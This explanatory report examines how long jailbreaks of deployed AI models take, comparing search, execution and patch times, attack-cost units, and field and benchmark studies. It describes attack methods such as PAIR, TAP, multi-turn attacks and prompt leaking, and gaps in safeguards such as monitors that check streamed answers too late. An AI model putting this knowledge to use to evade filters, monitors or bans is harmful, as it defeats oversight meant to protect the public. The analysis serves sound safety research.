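# How fast deployed AI models can be jailbroken, and what that means for stopping attacks as they happen

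## What is being measured when a jailbreak is timed?

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for a weapon or working code for a cyberattack. People who test AI systems often report how long a jailbreak took, but their figures vary widely. A widely quoted figure for live applications is 42 seconds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of testing by the government body, reports that jailbreaking one well-defended model took over seven hours of expert effort. Both figures can be right, because the first is the time taken to carry out an attack and the second is the time taken to find one. Davies (2025) used attack time throughout *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, but called it a "pretty rough metric".

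### One message through the safeguard stack

People rarely use a deployed model on its own. A safeguard stack, made up of refusal training, filters, monitors and account rules, stands between the user and a harmful answer.

The service runs an input filter on what the user sends, and this check must finish before the service releases the model's answer. The filter is usually an AI model itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, describes two common types: a general language model prompted to judge whether the text is harmful, and a classifier, which is trained only for that task and tends to be cheaper and faster to run.

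If the message passes, the model may still refuse it, because its developer has trained it on examples of requests to refuse. The Forum acknowledges that this training changes surface behaviour without removing the underlying capability, so a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a reworded one.

If the model starts to answer, an output monitor checks what it produces, either during generation or afterward. Some monitors check the text. Others, called linear probes, check the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word, and add very little delay. Many services stream answers, showing each piece to the user as the model generates it. If a monitor checks a streamed answer only once it is complete, the user has already been shown the earlier parts.

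Account-level monitoring looks for misuse across a user's messages and sessions, and usually responds by throttling the user (slowing them down) or banning them. It can detect a pattern that no single message shows, though the Forum warns that an attacker may spread the work over several accounts. People sometimes review what the automatic checks have flagged, and they judge hard cases better than the checks do, but more slowly.

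Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026: trained refusals, classifiers that act during the interaction, and later analysis of misuse patterns. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a "safety margin" that makes dangerous ones less likely to get through. This raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that a filter or monitor wrongly flags.

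### One bad answer and a reusable method

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot for a children's treasure hunt of forty questions and has told it never to reveal the answers. Ana asks about question 12 in an odd way and gets the answer thirty seconds later, but the same wording fails on question 13. Ben spends four hours trying out wordings and finds one that gets him 33 of the forty answers, at thirty seconds each. The museum could truthfully report that jailbreaking its chatbot took thirty seconds, or that it took four hours. It could also truthfully report about eight minutes per answer, which is Ben's total time divided by 33.

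Ben has a universal jailbreak, which he can reuse because it works on most harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the requests, and Ben's jailbreak exceeds it. Davies explains that testers care so much about reuse because a seriously harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, and somebody who needs forty answers gets little from a single success. Some jailbreaks fall between Ana's and Ben's. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. If a test doesn't specify which kind of jailbreak counts, the recorded time could be for any of them.

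Careful testers also stop the clock at different points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of production filters, testers had to get answers to eight harmful queries with one strategy, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, tested the surviving candidates on 72 requests in each domain and counted an answer only if three automated graders all passed it. Those graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks identified by human labels. Because strict grading misses some successes, it makes a search look somewhat longer than it was.

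### Three clocks

Search time is the time or effort it takes to find a jailbreak that works. Execution time runs from the first message of a live attack to the harmful answer. Patch time runs from when the defender learns of a jailbreak to when the deployed system blocks it. Ben's search time is four hours and his execution time is thirty seconds. The patch time is however long the museum's staff take to block the jailbreak after a parent complains.

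The attacker controls most of the search, within the limits of skill and money, and can do much of it out of the defender's sight by reading forums or trying ideas on another model. The defender sees only the attempts that reach its servers, and may not recognise them as the work of one person. The search can take almost no time if someone else has already published the method. The UK AI Security Institute's easier test took ten minutes because the expert could find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour test required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar, but a novice who is given the finished attack can skip that work.

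Proposals for grading jailbreaks similarly separate finding a technique from using it. Anthropic's draft severity scale of July 2026 scores how easily someone can obtain a technique separately from how much effort it takes to use once the attacker has the "recipe". The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which followed in November, gives separate grades for "ease of discovery" and "ease of deployment", each from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), a zero for discovery means that the attacker needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure, and a zero for deployment means that a highly knowledgeable person must steer the attack. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the framework is a first version and that the Forum invited comments on it until 21 December 2026. Neither scale is in hours, so they correspond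 only loosely to search time and execution time. But a method can be hard to find and easy to use, and a single number for "difficulty" would hide that.

Attacker and defender share control of execution time. The attacker decides how many messages to send and whether to automate them. The defender determines how fast the model writes and how many messages an account may send in an hour. During execution, the defender can see every message and every word of the answer because they pass through its systems, but those systems may not recognise the attack before the answer is complete.

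The developer controls patch time. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains from experience as head of FAR.AI that companies set their timetables for safeguard updates unilaterally and do not guarantee that they will act on a given finding. An attacker can only delay the start of patch time, by keeping quiet. Patch time excludes the period when a jailbreak is in use but the defender hasn't noticed, which could be longer than all three clocks together. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* gives this sort of problem as the reason the company keeps customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5, since it wants to be able to research and mitigate jailbreaks. Patch time also assumes that the developer runs the model. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run a copy, and no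 later fix will reach it.

### Units of attack cost

Clocks are only one way to express what an attack costs. Five units recur in the literature.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One user message and the model's reply to it | Earlier conversations that failed |
| Query | One call to the target model, whether or not it belongs to a longer conversation | Work on other models, and the attacker's own thinking |
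| Second | Elapsed time, often of a single live attack | Preparation |
| Expert hour | A skilled person's working time | Computing costs, and how an unskilled person would fare |
| Dollar | The price of model calls, of labour, or of both | Whatever the estimate takes for granted, such as ready-made tools |

Tests usually limit the attacker to a maximum number of queries, called a query budget, and report an attack success rate. This is either the share of harmful requests that ever get a harmful answer or the share of attempts that do. If a tester tries ten requests twenty times each and each request succeeds exactly once, the attack success rate is 100% of requests but 5% of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which was 5.7% in November 2026 for requests about chemical weapons put to Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every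 attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about eighteen attempts on average, but the same 5.7% could also come from a mix of requests that succeed immediately and requests that never do.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that run over several turns, offers a simple way to combine effort with success:

cost per successful jailbreak = average effort per request ÷ attack success rate (by request)

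An attacker who uses an average of 20 queries on each of 100 requests, and breaks 25 of them, has used 80 queries per success. The number of requests cancels out, so tests of different sizes can be compared. The paper then divides this figure by the figure for the same model without the defence. If the undefended model takes 4 queries per success, the defence has made attacks take twenty times as many queries. This ratio has no unit, but it still depends on the unit in which the test measured effort. Twenty times as many queries may take a program only a few more minutes, but take a person typing them a week.

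A jailbreak's query count or cost can't be converted into time without knowing how many queries run at once. For example, 1,000 queries of ten seconds each take almost three hours if run one after another, but only 100 seconds if run a hundred at a time, and the cost is the same.

Counting only queries to the target leaves out some of the machine work. Automated attacks also use helper models to write attempts and judge the results, and *JailbreakSkill* (2026) counts those calls separately. In the first stage of its tests, the attack method TAP averaged about 39 helper calls per starting item for writing and sorting attempts, and another 6 for judging them. For another method, PAIR, the averages were about 7 and 8. These calls don't go to the target, so the defender won't see them unless the attacker rents the helper from the company that runs the target.

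The number of attempts a jailbreak takes depends on the attacker's skill, so attempts can't be reliably converted into hours. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attack variants at random and found that 63 of them were universal jailbreaks for the model Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. One experienced tester then put together 500 variants by hand from the same parts, and 385 of those worked. Knowing what to try raised the success rate per variant about twelvefold.

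A total given in expert hours may be partly calculated and include time that nobody worked. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a test in which the main red team (testers who play the attacker) does not lose its accounts, because constant bans would interrupt its search and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells the testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the service's identity checks. This is a sensible way to account for bans. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the testers reported their own development time, and the query total counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, to exclude people who were there for other purposes.

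Dollar figures perhaps deserve the most suspicion, even though they look the most comparable. FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and the organisation says that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. The bounties in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with maximum payouts of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign, are what a defender will pay to hear about a jailbreak. An attacker's costs could be much lower or higher.

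### Before delivery and after

A defence can act before or after the user has the harmful answer. Input filters and output monitors can block the answer before delivery if they finish within the execution time and, when the service streams its answers, before the harmful passage appears on the screen. Every user waits for these checks, so they have to be quick, use little compute, and decide from the conversation so far. Bans, human review, police reports and patches mostly come after delivery, when the answer can't be taken back, but they can draw on more evidence and take longer.

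The value of a late response therefore depends on what the attacker still needs. If the museum shuts Ana out after question 12, it gains nothing, since she already has the only answer she was going to get. If it shuts Ben out after his fifth answer, it keeps the other 28 from him, at least until he comes back under another name or passes his wording to a friend, at which point only a patch will help.

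## How fast do attacks on live applications succeed?

The claim that a jailbreak takes 42 seconds comes from an October 2024 study of attacks on more than 2,000 live applications. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI applications, published the study, and its chief executive, Sarig (2024), gave the main results in *The State of Attacks on GenAI*. Attackers took 42 seconds on average to complete an attack and needed five interactions to succeed. One in five jailbreak attempts got past the application's guardrails, and 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data. The shortest attack took 4 seconds and the longest 14 minutes, according to SC Media. The data covered three months, according to Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed*.

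Field data like these are scarce. Pillar recorded people who chose their own targets and gave up when they liked, whereas in a laboratory the tester picks the requests and decides when to stop. Sarig concludes that the speed of attacks makes real-time protection "essential rather than optional", but his company sells real-time protection. That is a reason to look closely at how Pillar arrived at its figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

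### What the average covers

In his list of findings, Sarig gives 42 seconds as the time needed to "complete an attack", which could include failed attacks. Further down the same page, he calls it the average for "successful jailbreak attacks". On that page and on the download page for its report *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, Pillar Security does not define an attack, say how many it recorded or give a median.

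Most later writers chose the more alarming reading. Jackson, in *20% of Generative AI ‘Jailbreak’ Attacks Succeed, With 90% Exposing Sensitive Data*, wrote that attackers need 42 seconds "to break through". IBM's *AI jailbreak* uses the same wording and changes Pillar's minimum of 4 seconds to "less than 4 seconds". Security Boulevard calls the 4-second case an attempt, so the fastest attack in the study may have failed.

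An average time that includes failed attacks is a poor guide to how long a successful attack takes. Suppose 20% of attacks succeeded. If successes took 10 seconds on average and failures took 50, the average for all attacks would be 42 seconds (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50). It would also be 42 seconds if successes took 100 seconds and failures took 27.5.

Including failed attacks could raise or lower the average length. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes 7,525 automated attacks with a limit of eight turns each. The successes averaged 3.3 turns and every failure ran to the limit, so including the failures would raise the average. On a live website, people can leave after a single refusal, and if many do, including their failed attempts would lower it.

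A median would help too, because a few long attacks can pull up an average. If two attacks in every hundred lasted 14 minutes, the other 98 would have averaged about 26 seconds, even though the overall average was 42. Turn counts in controlled tests are skewed in the same way. The 998 successes in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) averaged 3.08 turns, but 289 took one turn and the longest took 19.

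### Two checks on the figures

Sarig says that attacks are happening "at machine speed". Five interactions in 42 seconds is about 8 seconds each, including the chatbot's reply time. A person pasting in prepared messages could keep up that pace, but so could a program that had to wait for long replies, so we can't tell from the average which one was attacking.

There is some reason to think that many of the attackers were people typing or pasting. When Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 popular AI web applications in late 2024, it worked by hand because web pages are hard to attack automatically on a large scale. Sarig reports that some attackers used tools to generate many variations, but he doesn't give separate times for them, which are needed to support the claim about machine speed.

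The other check is whether the five interactions and the 20% success rate are the same finding. If an "attempt" means one interaction and one in five succeeds, there are on average five interactions per success (1 ÷ 0.2 = 5), so the first figure would add no information to the second.

If an attempt instead means a whole attack, the two figures are separate, and a success takes longer than the headline figure because four attacks fail for each one that works. If 42 seconds is the average for all attacks, dividing it by the success rate gives 210 seconds, or three and a half minutes, of attacking per success.

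Sarig also writes that attackers try to jailbreak applications "often dozens of times". Two dozen attacks of average length would take nearly 17 minutes, longer than the longest attack in the study. So if each try was a whole attack, Pillar probably recorded one persistent person as many separate attacks. In the museum example, that would be like timing each of Ben's wordings separately instead of timing his full four hours.

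### What the attackers got, and from what

Successful attacks in Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI* usually resulted in a leak. According to the Cyentia library's catalogue entry for the report, these attacks exposed sensitive information mainly through prompt leaking, in which a chatbot reveals its operator's instructions. Those instructions can contain business data or personal information, so a leak can do real damage. But a chatbot that reveals its instructions hasn't necessarily given the kind of help with weapons or cyberattacks that the strongest safeguards are meant to stop, and the time needed to obtain a leak is a poor guide to the time needed to obtain that help.

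Pillar also pooled jailbreaks with prompt injections, which are instructions embedded in an input to make a model take actions that its operator hasn't authorised. SC Media describes the study's examples as achieving "at least partial success", so some may have achieved only part of what the attacker wanted.

About three quarters of the applications were modest ones, with support chatbots making up 57.6% and chatbots for personalised customer interactions another 17.3%. However, customer service drew only 25% of the attacks, and the 42-second average is over attacks, not applications, so it doesn't describe customer service alone. A breakdown of times by type of application would show whether the other attacks took longer.

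The attacks targeted models from 2024, most often OpenAI's GPT-4 among commercial models and Meta's Llama 3 among those with published weights. Security Boulevard reports that some attackers were only curious or making mischief. They might have stopped at the first amusing answer, whereas someone who wanted a working weapon would have had to continue.

Pillar's telemetry also covers only the attacks that Pillar recognised. An attacker who spent an hour gradually leading a chatbot to a harmful answer, without sending any message that looked suspicious, might not appear in the data. If long attacks are harder to recognise than short, crude ones, the average will understate how long attacks take.

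### Field data since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a comparable timing for the applications of 2025 or 2026. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers more than 2 million real conversations, but it measures how complex jailbreaks are, not how long they take. In *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026*, Rojas-Carulla discusses attacks that his team at the security company Lakera analysed in the last quarter of 2025, some from systems that Lakera protects and others from its hacking game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker. He focuses mainly on how soon attackers start probing a new capability after it appears, rather than how long their attacks take to succeed.

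In March 2025 the security company Pangea ran a contest to get past the guardrails of three virtual rooms of increasing difficulty. More than 800 participants made nearly 330,000 attempts, roughly 400 each, and about one attempt in ten got past basic guardrails, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. That is half of Pillar's success rate, though the comparison is only partial. If those attempts had come at Pillar's pace of about 8 seconds each, a success would have taken 84 seconds instead of 42. Contestants know they are facing a guardrail and have a month to beat it, so their persistence may not be typical of visitors to a shop's website.

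Pangea also found that a failed message could succeed when sent again unchanged, because the systems do not always respond identically. An attacker with a finished jailbreak may therefore have to send it more than once, and the execution time will vary between uses even if the jailbreak and the defence stay the same.

The Next Web reports that in controlled tests of newer models, researchers at Cisco got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The match with Pillar's five interactions is a coincidence and doesn't confirm Pillar's figures. Cisco's researchers were steering conversations towards biological weapons, and a count of turns doesn't give a time in seconds.

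Changes since 2024 have probably pushed the field average in both directions. Some services now have much stronger safeguards, but Check Point Research describes phishing kits for sale in 2026 that contain a language model with the jailbreak already built in. Buyers don't have to search for a jailbreak, and the attack may be over as soon as the model has written its answer. A single new average would be hard to interpret because it would mix those buyers with people struggling against well-defended services.

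### Jailbreaks within minutes of a release

Security companies also publish jailbreak times for newly released models. *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) is a press release about a model that Anthropic had released five days earlier. It comes from AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that sells automated attack testing and real-time guardrails. The company also says it had previously broken through the filters of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes.

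AIM Intelligence says that it bypassed the safeguards "in just 30 minutes following its release". This could mean that the team finished half an hour after the model came out, or that it worked on the model for half an hour at some later point.

AIM Intelligence says that Claude gave detailed instructions for making biochemical weapons. It names sarin and smallpox in one paragraph, and anthrax and smallpox in another. It calls the weakness "near-universal" across several sensitive topics, but it doesn't say how many requests it tried, how many succeeded or who judged the answers. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the team found a universal jailbreak or collected a few striking answers. Thirty minutes would be remarkably fast for a reusable biological jailbreak, but much less remarkable for one bad answer. By comparison, Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute's experts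 needed five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

No one outside AIM Intelligence seems to have checked the claims about either model. The press release was distributed by EIN Presswire, which disclaims responsibility for accuracy. The claim about Gemini first reached English readers through articles such as Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025), which relayed a report in South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper. According to that article, the researchers themselves called the smallpox instructions "viable". Android Authority asked Google for comment, but its article includes no reply. Notebookcheck calls the test an internal experiment, and Gizbot reports that the prompts, conversations and full results are unpublished. Withholding the prompts is sensible when the subject is smallpox, but AIM Intelligence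 could still have had an independent expert grade the answers, or published its success rate.

The 30-minute figure also excludes most of the preparation. AIM Intelligence had already announced several papers on attacking AI models, including two accepted to the main ACL 2025 conference, a leading one in language research. One of those papers is about condensing multi-turn attacks into a single message. A team with a stock of tested methods can try them on a new model as soon as it appears. If one works, the recorded time is close to the time needed to run the attack, or to pick the right method.

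A developer did examine one launch claim, and disputed almost all of it. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he said were forbidden answers. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available from public sources. It said that he had used conversation to get past the model's refusals, but that the separate classifiers guarding against the most dangerous uses had stayed in place. A wider review of recent use found no evidence of a serious bypass.

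Anthropic has as much interest in denying a jailbreak as a security company has in announcing one, so its account doesn't settle the matter. But it does show how a jailbreak time reported on launch day can mislead even if the screenshots are genuine. A tester may record a success when the reply came from the older model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. Overcoming the model's trained refusals is also only part of getting through all the safeguards, so the time it takes is only part of the total.

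A limited jailbreak can still have large consequences. In 2026, the US government acted against Anthropic's models over what Anthropic described as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

### How long a live attack lasts

Despite its gaps, Pillar's study gives a rough upper limit on execution time for the applications it covered. The longest attack lasted 14 minutes, so no successful attack took longer than that. Successes averaged 42 seconds if the study's average covers only them. If it covers all attacks, and one in five succeeded, successes averaged at most 210 seconds, because at that length they would account for all of the recorded time. Either way, people who successfully attacked an ordinary chatbot in 2024 typically did so within a few minutes of starting, provided that Pillar didn't split longer efforts into several attacks.

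These limits don't apply to a service like Fable 5, where an attacker may need far more messages or may never get a dangerous answer. They also don't show how long it takes to collect the dozens of answers a serious project would require. Telemetry starts with the first message to reach the application, so it leaves out the time spent searching before that.

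## How many attempts does one harmful answer take?

Researchers can count every attempt in a controlled test, but rarely in field data. In most of these tests, the attacker tries to get one harmful answer at a time, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

### Calls per success

*Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su et al., 2026) compared automated attacks on eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and several open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. The requests came from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests that many jailbreak papers use. Two Llama models and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by majority vote.

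| Attack method | Mean calls per success | Share of requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 35.3 | 47.0% |
| TAP | 26.4 | 65.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 11.7 | 81.8% |
| X-Teaming | 9.5 | 91.7% |
| SLIP (the authors' own method) | 7.9 | 94.7% |

These call counts include calls to any helper model that writes the attempts, but not calls to the judges. PAIR makes about one helper call for each query to the target, so probably only about 18 of its 35 calls reached the target. That fits the title of the 2023 paper that introduced it, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. SLIP has no separate attacker model, so most of its 7.9 calls go to the target. PAIR uses more than four times as many calls as SLIP, but only a little over twice as many queries to the target.

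The paper doesn't make clear whether PAIR's average number of calls per success includes the calls spent on requests where it failed. PAIR failed on 53% of requests, or about 1.1 failures for each success. If the average leaves out those calls, and PAIR made 60 calls before giving up on a request, including them would add about 68 calls per success and roughly triple the average.

The target model matters as much as the attack method. PAIR needed 52.7 calls per success on GPT-5.1. It got harmful answers to only 3.7% of requests on Claude Opus 4.5, where even SLIP failed on 39%.

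### What extra queries buy

Another approach is to set a query limit and count how many requests succeed within it. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 AdvBench requests and limits from 5 to 40 queries, counting only calls to the target model. Across five small open-weight models, the attack got a harmful answer to 84.4% of requests within 10 queries and 86.8% within 40. It succeeded much less often against Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, getting a harmful answer to 14% of requests within 5 queries, 19% within 10 and 31% within 40.

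If every attempt had the same chance p of success, and no attempt affected another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attempt that works 1% of the time. Ninety such attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success.

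The formula predicts much higher success rates than Tan and colleagues found. A 14% success rate within 5 queries implies about 3% per query, which would give 70% within 40 queries, but the actual rate was 31%. For the open-weight models, 84.4% within 10 queries would imply 99.9% within 40, but the actual rate was 86.8%.

The main reason is probably that some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half of the requests and a 1% chance on the other half. Ten attempts at each request will succeed on nearly all of the easy ones and about 10% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. Using the average chance of 25.5% in the formula would give 95%. The error is larger for an attacker who wants answers to 90% of the requests. Eight attempts at each would be enough if every request had the average chance, but it would really take about 160, because nearly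 all the requests still unanswered after eight attempts are hard ones.

Attempts also aren't independent, because an automated attack revises its messages in response to refusals. This should make later attempts better. The success rates still rose slowly, so either differences between requests outweighed this improvement or the search stopped finding better messages.

### Why the mean misleads

In the example above, the easy requests take 2 attempts on average and the hard ones 100, so the mean is 51. Half of all requests succeed within five attempts, so the median is far lower. The median is more relevant to an attacker who needs any one answer, and the mean to one who needs all of them.

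In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked 40 open-weight models with 100 AdvBench requests each and no limit on the number of rounds. By their own scoring, they eventually succeeded on every request. The median was below 10 rounds for 31 of the models, but a few requests took hundreds. On Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, half of the requests took two rounds or fewer, while the hardest took 926. That one request used more than half of all the rounds spent on the model and raised the mean to 16.9. On a version of Mistral-7B, the mean was 4.5 rounds, but it would have been 1.3 without the hardest request.

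Each round of this attack samples at least 30 answers and then runs up to ten steps of optimisation, so a round is not equivalent to a single query. The attack also needs the model's weights. The figures therefore show how much difficulty varies between requests, but not how many queries an attack on a commercial service would take.

A cap on the number of rounds hides the few requests that take far more than the rest. When Xiu and colleagues stopped the attack after 30 rounds to compare it with others, it succeeded on 99% of requests against Mistral-7B. The missing 1% is probably the request that had needed 316 rounds without the cap. A cap turns such a slow success into an ordinary failure, which lowers the average number of rounds for the remaining successes.

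### Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8

The largest of these tests on recent commercial models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks without help from a human expert. An answer counted as harmful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

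Two attacks ran against all three targets. TAP searched for up to three steps per request, using the target's replies to choose its next messages. PAP made one attempt per request and got no feedback. The last column is the number of requests divided by the number of PAP successes.

| Target | TAP success rate (by request) | PAP success rate (by request) | PAP tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
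| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 33 |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 237 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 13 |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst. But a newer attacker model wrote the attacks on it, so some of the difference may come from the attacker.

Slightly more than half of TAP's successes came at the first of three steps (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). An even spread would have put a third of them there. These totals don't match the 393 and 685 confirmed successes that the study reports elsewhere, and it doesn't explain the difference. A step can include several messages, so a success at the first step may have taken more than one query.

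TAP failed on 95% of requests to Fable 5, so one success takes about 20 searches on average. Franco concludes from the early successes that a working jailbreak takes little effort, but that holds only for the requests that succeed. Someone who would accept any harmful answer can get one fairly easily, while someone who wants a particular answer will probably still have nothing after three steps.

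The study can't show how many more requests would have succeeded with a longer search. PAIR was allowed up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel searches and succeeded on 7.7% of the requests it tried on Opus 4.8, slightly below TAP's rate. This suggests searching longer adds little, but PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 request types, so the comparison is rough.

### Which safeguards were on

Franco's study did not model system prompts, output filters or monitoring, and he lists this as a limitation because they would reduce attack success in practice. He nevertheless concludes that the models were in "hardened configurations", without specifying what had been hardened. The safest reading is that the success rates mostly reflect the models' trained refusals.

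Some of Anthropic's own filters may still have been running. Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway, and Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. He interprets the empty replies as the model declining to answer, but a classifier blocking the requests could also have produced them. TAP also succeeded on only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8. A filter aimed at cyberattacks could explain that difference, but so could better refusal training.

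The empty replies explain most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 kept an advantage against PAP, which succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 3.1% on Opus 4.8.

For the jailbreak evaluation in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI attacks the model without its full production safeguards to measure one layer by itself. The attacks run over several turns, use strategies from internal red teams and can adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI reports how often the model withstands the worst case at each attacker budget, and warns that the results are "directional rather than definitive".

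### How the judge changes the count

The number of attempts per success depends on what counts as a success. Franco kept each judge's verdicts, so he could recalculate the success rates for different numbers of required votes. With TAP and PAP combined, 10.4% of requests to Opus 4.8 succeeded if one vote out of five was enough, 5.8% if four were required, and 1.4% if all five judges had to agree. The same answers therefore give about 10 requests per success under the loosest rule and about 73 under the strictest. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are required, but better when three or more are.

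The judges disagreed widely. Of the answers the attack software flagged as successes, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%. The panel reviewed only flagged answers, so it could remove false successes but couldn't recover real successes the software had missed.

Checking only for refusal phrases can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. By that check, one attack, which relied on translation, succeeded on 96.0% of requests. Its success rate was 2.7% when a model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the answers from one target and found that 31 of the 50 had merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

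The judges don't differ only in strictness, so readers can't simply adjust for the difference. A third judge, a trained classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7% and a different attack at zero. The model that scored usefulness gave that second attack 37.3%.

The attacker also needs a way to judge when to stop. Tan and colleagues had a scoring model rate each answer from 0 to 1 and stopped the attack once an answer scored high enough. Across the five open-weight models, stopping at 0.5 took 6.7 queries on average and succeeded on 83.2% of requests, as rated by an independent judge. Stopping at 0.8 took 13.0 queries and succeeded on 90.6%. Stopping at 0.9 took 22.3 queries and did not raise the success rate further. A person without a scoring model who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one may stop too early or keep going after getting what they needed.

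### How the number of tries changes the rate

Changing how many answers each attack is allowed per request can reverse their ranking. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues on the model Vicuna-7B, a rewriting attack allowed up to 25 answers succeeded on 64% of requests, while a rival allowed only one succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the rival rose to 66%. The change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain all of the reversal.

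A model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer it if asked again, even without a jailbreak. The same researchers sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, and sampled 100 answers to each. With one answer per request, the success rate had been zero according to all three judges. With 100, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. One author read the answers informally and estimated about 42%.

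More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the same repeated-attempts formula gives a 63% chance that it will count at least one of 100 harmless answers as a successful attack. OpenAI similarly expects results on its own test to vary more as the attacker's budget rises, because a high budget requires both the model and the grader to hold up in every scenario.

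### Attacks that run over several turns

In 2024, people were better than automated attacks at working over several turns. That year, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, hired experienced testers to attack models protected by published defences. The testers got harmful answers to more than 70% of requests, while reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences were below 10%. Scale AI's collection of these jailbreaks contains 2,912 messages in 537 conversations, or about 5.4 messages each. It leaves out failed conversations, so the testers' average number of messages per success was higher. By 2026, the better automated methods in the table by Kulshreshtha and colleagues also worked over several turns, and needed fewer calls than the older methods, PAIR and TAP.

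Average turn counts can make attacks look faster than they are when conversations are cut off before the attack succeeds. In the *PsychoPass* tests, every failed attack stopped at the limit of eight turns. Success would have taken more than eight turns, if it was possible at all. Counting each failure as eight turns therefore makes the average too low, and leaving failures out makes it even lower.

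Survival analysis deals with this problem. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the trial. Here a conversation "survives" as long as the model has given no harmful answer. The hazard at a given turn is the share of conversations still going at that turn in which the harmful answer then arrives. Multiplying the shares that survive each turn gives the share that survive them all:

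share surviving t turns = (1 − hazard at turn 1) × … × (1 − hazard at turn t)

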